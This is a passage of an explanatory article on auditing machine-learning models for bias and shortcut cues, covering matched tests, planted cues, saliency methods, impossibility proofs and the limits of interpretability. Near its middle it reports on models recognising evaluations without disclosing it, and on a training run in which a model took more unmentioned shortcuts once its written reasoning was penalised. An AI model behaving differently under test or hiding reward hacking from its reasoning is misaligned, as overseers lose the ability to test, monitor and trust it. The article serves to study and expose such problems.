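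Real speakers differ in more than accent, so a result may reflect a few unusual voices or recordings. *VIBE* (2026) therefore repeated its accent test with a second set of recordings, from 24 speakers with different first languages. The models' ranking by accent bias was similar in both sets (rank correlation 0.76). In both, bias was strongest when models gave advice and weakest when they reviewed candidates.

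A matched test can also miss unfairness that a comparison of groups would catch. Suppose a hiring model gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks, which are more common among women. Changing the name on an application from male to female leaves the break in place, so the score stays the same and the model passes, even though women as a group still receive lower scores. Auditors also cannot change some attributes separately. They cannot change the patient's sex in a chest X-ray and keep everything else the same, and a first name may suggest age and social class as well as ethnicity.

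### Adding a suspected cue

If the data audit found a possible shortcut, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray, the auditor can add the marker to images without it, remove it from images that have it, and check whether the model's answers change.

The auditor should also record the model's scores. In the earlier worked example, the marker outweighed the shadow on the lung, so reversing the marker would flip every answer. If the weights were swapped, reversing the marker would flip no answers, but the network's confidence would fall from 99% to 77% wherever the marker and shadow had agreed. A count of flipped answers would not show this influence, which could decide the answer at a hospital where the shadows are fainter.

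Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, likewise looked beyond error rates. They studied systems that verify a speaker's identity or detect fake voices, changed the training and test data, and analysed the resulting scores with a linear mixed-effects model. A simple model of this type is

s_ij = β₀ + β₁c_ij + u_j + ε_ij

Here s_ij is the score for recording i of speaker j, and c_ij is 1 if the recording contains the cue and 0 if not. The term u_j allows for speakers who usually score high or low, and ε_ij is the remaining variation. The estimate of β₁ is the cue's average effect on the score, adjusted for differences between speakers.

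Any unfamiliar mark may disturb an image classifier, so the auditor should also try a meaningless mark of the same size. If the hospital's marker has a larger effect, that is evidence that the network learned something about that marker. The test can also miss a network's reliance on the real marker if the pasted one looks too different for the network to respond to it.

### Automated search for unknown weaknesses

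These tests all start with a suspected bias, and software can now suggest some of the biases to test for. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, a system that uses a language model to investigate an image classifier. The language model examines the images that score highest for a category such as "teacher", proposes an attribute that might explain the scores, and then generates or edits images to test the idea.

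SAIA tests its conclusion on two new sets of generated images. Both sets show teachers, but only one includes the suspected attribute, such as a classroom. If the two sets' scores are too close, SAIA revises its conclusion and starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds, with a limit of ten.

To measure how well this works, the researchers needed classifiers with known weaknesses. They built 130, each by joining an object detector to a second detector that looked for an attribute. One, for example, gave birds a lower score when the picture had no beach. The attributes covered 18 types, including colour, background, and a person's age or gender.

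SAIA's explanations predicted the classifiers' scores better than explanations from three simpler methods did, and they improved with each round of checking. The advantage was moderate. In the reported comparisons, a language model asked which of two explanations was closer to the truth chose SAIA's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Ten further classifiers each relied on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five classifiers that required them together, but in only one of the five that responded to either. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stopped searching once it had found one attribute. An auditor who fixes the first bias that such a tool reports should therefore run the tool again.

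SAIA also did worse on associations that run against stereotype, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to men. The researchers attribute this to the language model's expectations, which shape the hypotheses it tests. This is a serious weakness, because an auditor needs the most help with biases that nobody would expect. The artificial classifiers may also be easier to investigate than real ones, because a short phrase was enough to describe each bias.

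SAIA found plausible weaknesses in real models. CLIP, a widely used image model, relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The second finding could matter for a self-driving car, since people also cross elsewhere. But SAIA tested its explanations on generated images, where a pedestrian away from a crosswalk may also look different in other ways. A developer should confirm the finding with real photographs before acting on it.

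### Why a passed test is weak evidence

If a model makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen cases, an auditor can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would make no errors on 300 cases only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This bound applies only to the population the cases were drawn from, and estimating accuracy at another hospital takes other methods. Tests that use matched inputs or added cues are narrower still, because a model that ignores one marker may depend on another that the auditor never tried.

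A high average can also hide inconsistent answers. Suppose a model has an independent 3% chance of error each time it answers a question. It scores 97% when it answers every question once, but it would answer the same question correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time. An auditor who asks a language model each question once, in one wording, may therefore miss unfair answers that users will encounter. Repeating the questions in several wordings gives a better estimate of how often unfair answers occur.

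Language models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and an auditor cannot count on them to reveal that they have recognised it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy research group IAPS, reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, judging by its tests of models before release, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

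These figures do not come from tests of social bias, and a model may recognise a test without changing its answers. But a model could recognise a bias test from a job application with an obviously invented name and career, or from two identical applications in the same conversation. Auditors can reduce the risk by adapting real documents, sending each version in a separate conversation, and comparing the results with records of the model's answers in ordinary use.

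## Whether explanations of single predictions reveal an unknown bias

Explanation methods might help an auditor who does not yet suspect any particular cue. They estimate which parts of the input, which concepts or which training examples led to a single prediction. If a pneumonia detector relies on a metal token at the edge of the X-ray, an explanation could highlight the token, and the auditor might notice the problem.

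### How explanation methods work

Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output. For images, software usually displays the scores as a heatmap, or saliency map, laid over the picture. The simplest score is the gradient ∂S/∂x_j, where S is the network's output for a class, such as "pneumonia", and x_j is the brightness of pixel j. It measures how fast S changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter.

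The gradient can miss a cue that has already had its full effect. Imagine that S depends only on the brightness x of a marker, rising until x reaches 1 and then staying level, so that S(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although removing the marker would lower S from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by comparing the input with a baseline b, often a black image, and averaging the gradients along the straight path between them:

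IG_j(x) = (x_j − b_j) ∫₀¹ [∂S/∂x_j at b + α(x − b)] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions of all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(b), which is called completeness. SHAP, another popular method, averages the effect of including a feature over many combinations of the other features, and it is also complete.

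Several methods are variations on these ideas. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation calculates gradients as usual but discards negative values as it works back through the network. LIME randomly changes or hides parts of the input, then fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs.

Concept scores measure whether a network responds to something a person can name, such as stripes. In the best-known method, TCAV, the auditor collects images that show the concept and images that do not, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The classifier's weights give a direction v in the space of activations. For an image with activations h, the network's sensitivity to the concept is

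∇S(h) · v

A positive value means that moving the activations slightly towards the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images with a positive value.

Influence functions and similar methods rank training examples by their estimated effect on one prediction. If the top-ranked X-rays all carry the same hospital tag, the tag may be the reason for the prediction.

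### The classifier that used snow

A 2016 experiment did much to make explanations popular. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures chosen so that the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. When the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. Before seeing the explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students named snow as something the classifier might be using, and afterwards 25 did.

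The experiment shows that an explanation can draw attention to a large, familiar cue. But nearly half the students had thought of snow without an explanation, and the researchers had chosen a cue that is easy to see and name. The effects of a hospital's scanner settings on an image would be harder to recognise.

### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can expose a cue the user does not know about. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. In each collection, they added a small text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class as the cue. In the hand X-rays, for example, a hospital tag marked the pre-puberty class.

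The researchers first had to confirm that a network relied on the cue. They took images without the cue that the network assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many moved to the class j that the cue marked:

spurious score = P(answer with cue = j | answer without cue ≠ j)

If a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to pre-puberty, its score is 0.90. The researchers counted a network as reliant on a cue if its score for that cue was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

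They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag in the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
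| Known cue | Reliant network on tagged images, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Reliant and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Normal and reliant networks on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The known-cue results are fairly good, because someone who suspected the tag and looked at tagged images would usually see it highlighted. The false-alarm results are worse, because networks that ignored the tag produced moderately similar heatmaps. For dog breeds, the gradient heatmaps of normal networks matched the ideal "tag only" map slightly better (0.76) than those of reliant networks (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

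The cause-for-concern measure represents an auditor who has only untagged images. A high value means that heatmaps from a network that relies on the tag look normal. The researchers concluded that the methods would not alert such an auditor, but the values are low for three of the four methods, so those heatmaps did differ from a normal network's. The conclusion is still reasonable for a person, because nothing in a heatmap of an untagged hand would suggest a tag, and a person normally has no matching normal network for comparison.

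All the attribution methods were poor at detecting the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. TCAV detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for those concepts, but not the blur. Testing only medical concepts, such as particular finger joints, revealed no significant difference between networks that relied on the cue and normal ones. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Rankings of training examples included more images with the cue when the network relied on it, but to find the cue this way, an auditor would have to start from a test image that contained it and recognise what the top-ranked images had in common.

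### What 200 people made of the explanations

In the same study, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible misleading cues and gave the other no warning. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, top-ranked training examples or, in the control condition, only the classifier's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

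| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Reliant classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Reliant classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores gave the reliant classifier a median rating below the midpoint. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its rating from 4 to 3, so they may have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject it. The training examples did not help people distinguish the two classifiers.

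Across the study, explanations could confirm that a network relied on a visible cue if the user already suspected it. They did not reveal an unknown cue, and the heatmaps sometimes pointed to a cue the network was not using. The study covered only images, so it does not show how well explanations work for text.

### Signs that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) soon replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asking whether explanations contain information about a planted cue even when people fail to notice it. They replaced the human judge with a second classifier, which received an explanation and had to decide whether the network behind it relied on the cue. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the classifier had found no useful information.

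The cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 networks reliant on it and 100 normal ones to recognise simple drawn shapes. They trained the judging classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset of shapes and about 99% to 100% on another. With training examples as explanations, it was right 80% to 89% of the time on the first dataset and 68% to 87% on the second. With concept-based explanations, it was right 71% to 74% of the time on the first and 57% to 72% on the second.

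On the dataset where heatmaps worked best, accuracy was at least 98% even for images that lacked the cue and came from classes it did not mark. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would have alerted a person. This fits the earlier study, where the heatmaps of reliant and normal networks differed on untagged images but cause-for-concern values were low.

The result shows that the information exists, but it does not give an auditor a way to find an unknown cue. To train the judging classifier, someone must first build dozens of networks that rely on the cue, so they must already know what it is. A classifier trained on networks that rely on squares and stripes would be more useful if it could also recognise a network that relies on a different cue. The networks also classified only simple shapes, and the gap in accuracy between the two datasets suggests that accuracy depends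 heavily on the task.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Someone who looks at a few heatmaps may also miss a cue because few images contain it. Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, makes a heatmap for every image and groups similar ones, so that each group should represent one of the network's strategies. The similarity between heatmaps h_i and h_j can be calculated as

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

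where ‖h_i − h_j‖ is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In a 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy to reveal an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They prepared nine versions of five image datasets. In most versions, only 10 of 1,000 images combined a given class with the less common value of the cue. They obtained usable groups for five of the nine versions. SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of a plain background, but it failed when the cue was gender and the task was to recognise blond hair. In one set of faces, where the cue was how bold a watermark looked, SpRAy singled out 30 unsmiling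 faces as having a bold watermark, but only 20% of them did.

Even the successes depended on knowing the cue in advance. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable results, so the researchers plotted the heatmaps by similarity and drew the groups by hand. They also had to try many settings, and they doubt that someone who did not know the cue would have reached the same result. The clarity of the heatmaps was not a reliable guide to the quality of the groups.

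SpRAy did find some patterns that nobody had planted. In the tissue data it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of some images from one hospital, and in the hair colour data it grouped them by background colour. These patterns might be useful to an auditor, although Delzer and Bender treat them as distractions from the cues they were looking for. The black bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it could have been a shortcut too.

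They also tested a method based on counterfactual explanations, which change an image as little as possible until the network's prediction changes. If a smile detector switches to "smiling" when the watermark becomes bolder and the mouth stays the same, the watermark is affecting the prediction. The user only has to judge whether the person in the altered picture is smiling, and does not have to name the cue in advance. Retraining on the altered pictures with corrected labels gave the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine versions. This is the most promising result for unknown cues, but a network trained on balanced data made the judgments instead of a person. A human expert might overlook a subtle change, and the method only works if the image generator can produce the relevant change.

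### Heatmaps that barely depend on the network

Some heatmaps look convincing because they trace the objects in the picture, regardless of what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this by replacing a trained image classifier's learned parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a heatmap that explains the network should change completely.

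Gradient heatmaps changed as the network's layers became random, and so did those of GradCAM, a method that uses the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same heatmaps throughout, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several groups of layers had become random. The ranking of pixels by the size of their scores also stayed similar, but the pattern of positive and negative scores soon became unrelated to the original.

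The formula for integrated gradients helps explain why the picture survives. Each score includes the factor x_j − b_j, so with a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero whatever the network computes. A white digit on a black background therefore stands out. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and these networks classified new images no better than chance. Heatmaps from integrated gradients still showed the digits clearly enough that an analyst could have mistaken the heatmaps for real explanations.

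*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the test depends on the task. It used pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave a visibly different heatmap for a random network, so it passed. A failure in the original test therefore does not prove that a method is useless for every network. The failure does offer a likely explanation for one of the results with planted tags, where guided backpropagation was the best method at highlighting a tag the network used but was also prone to highlighting a tag the network did not use. A text tag has sharp edges, so a method that favours edges will tend to highlight it whether or not the network uses it.

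### What a mathematical proof rules out

Better software cannot fix all of these problems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

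With one input, completeness fixes the attribution at S(x) − S(b), however S behaves between b and x. In the earlier example, S(x) = min(x, 1) with a baseline of zero, the attribution at x = 2 is 1, yet small changes in x have no effect. A positive attribution therefore does not mean that increasing the input would increase the output. If S(x) = x(2 − x) with the same baseline, the attribution at x = 2 is zero, yet raising x by 0.01 lowers the output by about 0.02, so an input with zero attribution can still affect the output.

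The general proof extends this. Suppose an auditor wants to know how the output behaves when one feature changes by up to δ from its present value. For any such behaviour and any attribution score, the researchers construct a network that has both, by bending its output in the gap between this neighbourhood and the baseline. A network that responds to a watermark and one that ignores it can therefore receive the same score. It follows that any rule for telling them apart from the attribution alone satisfies

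specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the rule's guaranteed chance of correctly identifying a network that responds to the watermark, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of correctly identifying one that does not. No rule can guarantee better results than tossing a coin, which achieves 0.5 for both.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the auditor asks about, which is usually true of a black image or a whole training set. The second is that the possible networks are varied enough to include the bent functions used in the proof. This holds for ordinary neural networks but not for linear models, which attribution methods describe correctly. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce networks that compute such functions.

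Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show which features mattered when changed by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in nearly all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. However, the image tests scored single pixels, and an auditor more often wants to know about a whole region, such as a tag. The experiments with planted tags show that heatmaps can locate a tag when a network relies on it.

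*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated. This matters for images because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead, but the auditor or the software then has to choose suitable groups.

The impossibility theorem leaves several options open. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, an auditor can run the network repeatedly with different values of the suspected feature. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, n random trials within a range δ detect an effect of size ε with probability

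1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a detection probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 trials. The method is a version of the added-cue test, so it also requires a suspected cue.

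### Preferences of the methods themselves

For text, an attribution method scores each word or punctuation mark. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested whether such methods favour certain positions or words for no good reason. They created random sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks and gave them random labels, so there was nothing to learn. They trained two small language models, BERT and ModernBERT, to predict the labels, and recorded which item each of six attribution methods scored highest.

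Over many sequences, an unbiased method should choose each position equally often. The researchers measured departures from this on a scale from 0 to 1. When ModernBERT classified sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.66 and strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 and LIME 0.07. All the methods explained the same networks, so the networks alone cannot account for the difference. The biases also varied between the two models and between training runs.

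Kamp and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect in real sentences. They trained the models to recognise texts about causes and effects, and presented the same three sentences in every possible order. BERT's explanations slightly favoured the last sentence. In the random data, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others was always the one that spread its choices least evenly. An auditor who uses several methods should therefore be wary of one that disagrees with the rest, though agreement between methods does not prove that they are right. If a heatmap for a hiring model always highlights the first line of an application, moving that line would show whether its content or its position is responsible.

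### A language model's account of its own reasons

A large language model can explain its answer in words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. These explanations seem much better than a heatmap because they can include a cue that the auditor never thought of. For example, if a model writes that an applicant's surname suggests poor English, the auditor has found a bias without testing for it.

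But the model produces its explanation or reasoning like any other text, one token at a time, and nothing in the procedure forces it to mention everything that affected the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the text becomes part of the model's input, but an explanation written afterwards cannot. In either case, the model may give the reasons that people usually give, such as a lack of experience.

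Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Google's October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts here are ways of completing a task without doing it as intended, rather than cues in the data. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to someone who monitored only the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

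The same mechanism could affect social bias, although the run did not concern it. If a developer penalises reasoning that mentions an applicant's ethnicity, the model may stop mentioning ethnicity but continue to use it. An auditor should ask whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning, and should compare the stated reasons with the results of matched tests. If a model's stated reason for rejecting an application is lack of experience, but it accepts the same application under another name, experience cannot explain the difference.

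## Why billions of parameters resist systematic inspection

Neither heatmaps nor a model's own words reliably expose an unknown bias, so an auditor with full access might consider reading the parameters themselves. The hard part is working out what the numbers mean. A person who read one parameter a second without a break would need about 222 years for a model with 7 billion parameters and about 31,700 years for one with a trillion, but a computer can read them far faster. At two bytes each, 7 billion parameters fill 14 gigabytes, which a processor that reads 3 terabytes a second gets through in about five thousandths of a second.

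### What a single parameter reveals

Suppose a pneumonia detector has a hidden unit, one between the input and the output, that responds to a hospital's marker. The unit multiplies the marker's brightness by one parameter, 3, and the output layer multiplies the result by a second parameter before adding it to the pneumonia score. The marker raises the score if the second parameter is 2, lowers it if the parameter is −2, and has no effect if it is 0. The first parameter is 3 in all three cases, so inspecting it alone can't show how the marker affects the score.

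The size of a parameter is also a poor guide to its importance. Many units pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Dividing such a unit's incoming parameters by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing ones by 1,000 leaves the network's answers unchanged. An incoming parameter of 3 and an outgoing one of 2 therefore have the same effect as 0.003 and 2,000, so a search for large parameters would pick out different ones in two networks that give identical answers.

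Reordering the hidden units within a layer also leaves the network's function unchanged, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing parameters. Three units have 6 possible orders. For 4,096 units, the number of orders has 13,020 digits. Two training runs can put the same marker detector in different positions, so finding it in one network doesn't tell an auditor where it is in the other. Fine-tuned models are easier to compare with their base models, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's parameters and usually leaves the units where they were. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) relied on this to compare each hidden unit, or neuron, of a fine-tuned language model with the same neuron in the base model.

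### Five concepts in two units

Within one network the units' positions are fixed, so the auditor could try to label the units one by one. That works only if each concept has its own unit. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) gives a counterexample from the image classifier Inception v1, where a single neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

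The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that hold five concepts. The arithmetic is simple if the concepts are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A concept at angle θ sets the two units to cos θ and sin θ, and if several concepts are present, their values add up. To read a concept from the activations h₁ and h₂, the next layer computes

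reading = h₁ cos θ + h₂ sin θ

| Concept | Angle | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading when only a cat is present | Reading when a car and a bridge are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Car | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Guitar | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Snow | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Bridge | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

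If the next layer ignores every reading below 0.4, it always recognises a concept that appears alone, but it mistakes a car and a bridge appearing together for a cat. Superposition is therefore useful only for concepts that rarely occur together. It also prevents us from labelling each unit with a single concept, because unit 1 responds to all five concepts and four of the five use both units.

The number of directions that fit in a list of activations with little interference grows exponentially with the list's length, so larger networks have room for far more. A list of 4,096 activations has only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but two directions chosen at random typically interfere by only about 0.016, compared with 0.31 or 0.81 in the example.

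Researchers disagree about how much of a language model uses superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the running list of activations to which each layer adds its results, but not in the neurons. This is partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and partly because the residual stream has more need of compression.

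### Combinations of units

Even a correct label for every unit would not explain what the units do together. Suppose two units both recognise the hospital, and the detector uses whichever activation is higher. Switching off only one of them doesn't change the detector's output, so an auditor who tests units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

A network with 100,000 units has about 5 billion pairs of units and 167 trillion triples. At a thousand tests a second, testing every pair would take 58 days and testing every triple about 5,300 years. The number of possible subsets doubles with every added unit, and 300 units have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe.

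### What the hardness proofs say

An algorithm might find the important combinations without trying them all. Computer scientists have studied when this is possible, and many of their results show that a problem is NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other difficult problems, such as scheduling and route planning, for which nobody has found one.

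In 2019, Wäldchen and colleagues studied how hard it is to explain a single decision by a classifier. They looked for the smallest set of inputs that, when held fixed, keeps the classifier's answer the same with a chosen probability, say 95%, while all the other inputs take random values. They proved that finding this set is at least as hard as the NP-hard problems just mentioned. Unless those problems can be solved quickly, no fast method can guarantee even a set close to the smallest size.

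In 2020, Barceló and colleagues compared types of model, partly by how hard it is to find the smallest number of yes-or-no inputs that must change to reverse a decision. A rejected loan applicant might want to know this number. It is quick to compute for a linear model, because the computer can change the most influential inputs first, but NP-hard for a network with hidden layers.

In a paper for the 2025 ICLR conference, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham extended the analysis to circuits, subsets of a network's components that supposedly each carry out one behaviour. They found that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable in simple layered networks, and that some remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough.

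These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works on every network, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. The networks that developers train may be easier than the worst case. Crew scheduling, for example, is NP-hard, yet airlines do it every day. An auditor may also accept a circuit that is not the smallest. According to cryptographic theory, however, someone could hide behaviour in a network so well that no practical inspection would find it.

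### Circuits with a guarantee

The smallest circuit matters because a larger one can be misleading. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy network with two yes-or-no inputs and six components. Suppose the first input records whether a job applicant is a woman, and the second whether the applicant holds a required licence. Component 1 is on if the applicant holds the licence. Components 2 and 3 are on if the applicant is a woman. Components 4 and 5 are on if exactly one of the two inputs is "yes", and component 6 is always off. The network outputs "yes" if an odd number of components are on.

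Components 2 and 3 cancel out, as do 4 and 5, so the answer depends only on the licence. Component 1 alone gives the network's answer in every case. Components 2 and 4 together also give it, but neither does alone. An auditor who found this second circuit would see two components that respond to sex and might accuse the network of discrimination, although its output does not depend on sex.

A less demanding search can be much faster. Adolfi and colleagues proposed accepting a circuit that has at least one essential component. Finding such a circuit among a million components takes about 20 checks, but it may include many irrelevant components. In the toy network, the first five components together would qualify.

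Hadad and colleagues also addressed the problem that a circuit can match the network on the tested images and fail on others that are almost identical. They removed components one at a time, keeping each removal if the remaining circuit still matched the network. The usual method checks this on sample images. Theirs uses a verifier, a program that proves mathematical statements about networks, to establish that

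‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the chosen range

Here f_C(z) is the circuit's output for image z, f_G(z) is the whole network's output, δ is the permitted difference, and the range covers every small change to the sample images. In the table, a circuit counts as robust if it matches the network throughout that range, as all the circuits found with the verifier did.

| Images | Average components, sampling | Average components, verifier | Robust circuits, sampling | Average time, verifier |
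|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Airport taxiways (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second, but most of the circuits it produced failed somewhere in the range. The guaranteed circuits were only slightly larger. In some further runs, the researchers also showed that a circuit was as small as possible. This required solving an NP-complete problem, which is hard in general but which modern software can often solve in practice.

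The experiments therefore confirm that useful guarantees are possible even though verification is hard in the worst case. But the networks were small image classifiers, and verifiers cannot yet handle the leading models. The guarantee also covers only small changes to particular images, and a hospital with different scanners would produce images that differ by far more than that.

### The argument from compression

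Some critics think it is misguided to try to explain large networks through their parts. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that an advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, or one paragraph, which is a billion times smaller. The essay argues that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far simpler model. A shorter account also has to leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks lie.

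The essay supports this with the record of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its neurons and circuits. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a model with 70 billion parameters used for one task, but those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. DeepMind later gave them less priority, after finding them worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

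The compression argument is a convincing objection to complete explanations, but an auditor often has a narrower question. An auditor can say in one sentence that the pneumonia detector used the hospital as a cue. This explains the drop in accuracy in Indiana, although it leaves out nearly everything else the network computes. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because an explanation that fits 99% of a model's decisions could still be wrong about every member of a small minority.

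The track record covers methods up to early 2025, and the failure of particular methods does not prove that no method can succeed. AI Frontiers objects to starting from individual components but still recommends looking inside the model, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons.

The essay was partly a response to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had predicted a month earlier that researchers would have something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Amodei cited more than 30 million concepts that Anthropic had located in one of its commercial models, but he estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so his evidence covered only a small part of what a model represents.

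Ayonrinde and Jaburi offered a more philosophical defence in 2025. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. They think the field can succeed only if an optimistic assumption about explanations is true, and they state that assumption as a conjecture, not a result. Their work clarifies what the two sides disagree about, but it does not measure how much of any network people can understand.

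### New evidence that neurons are readable

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement task.

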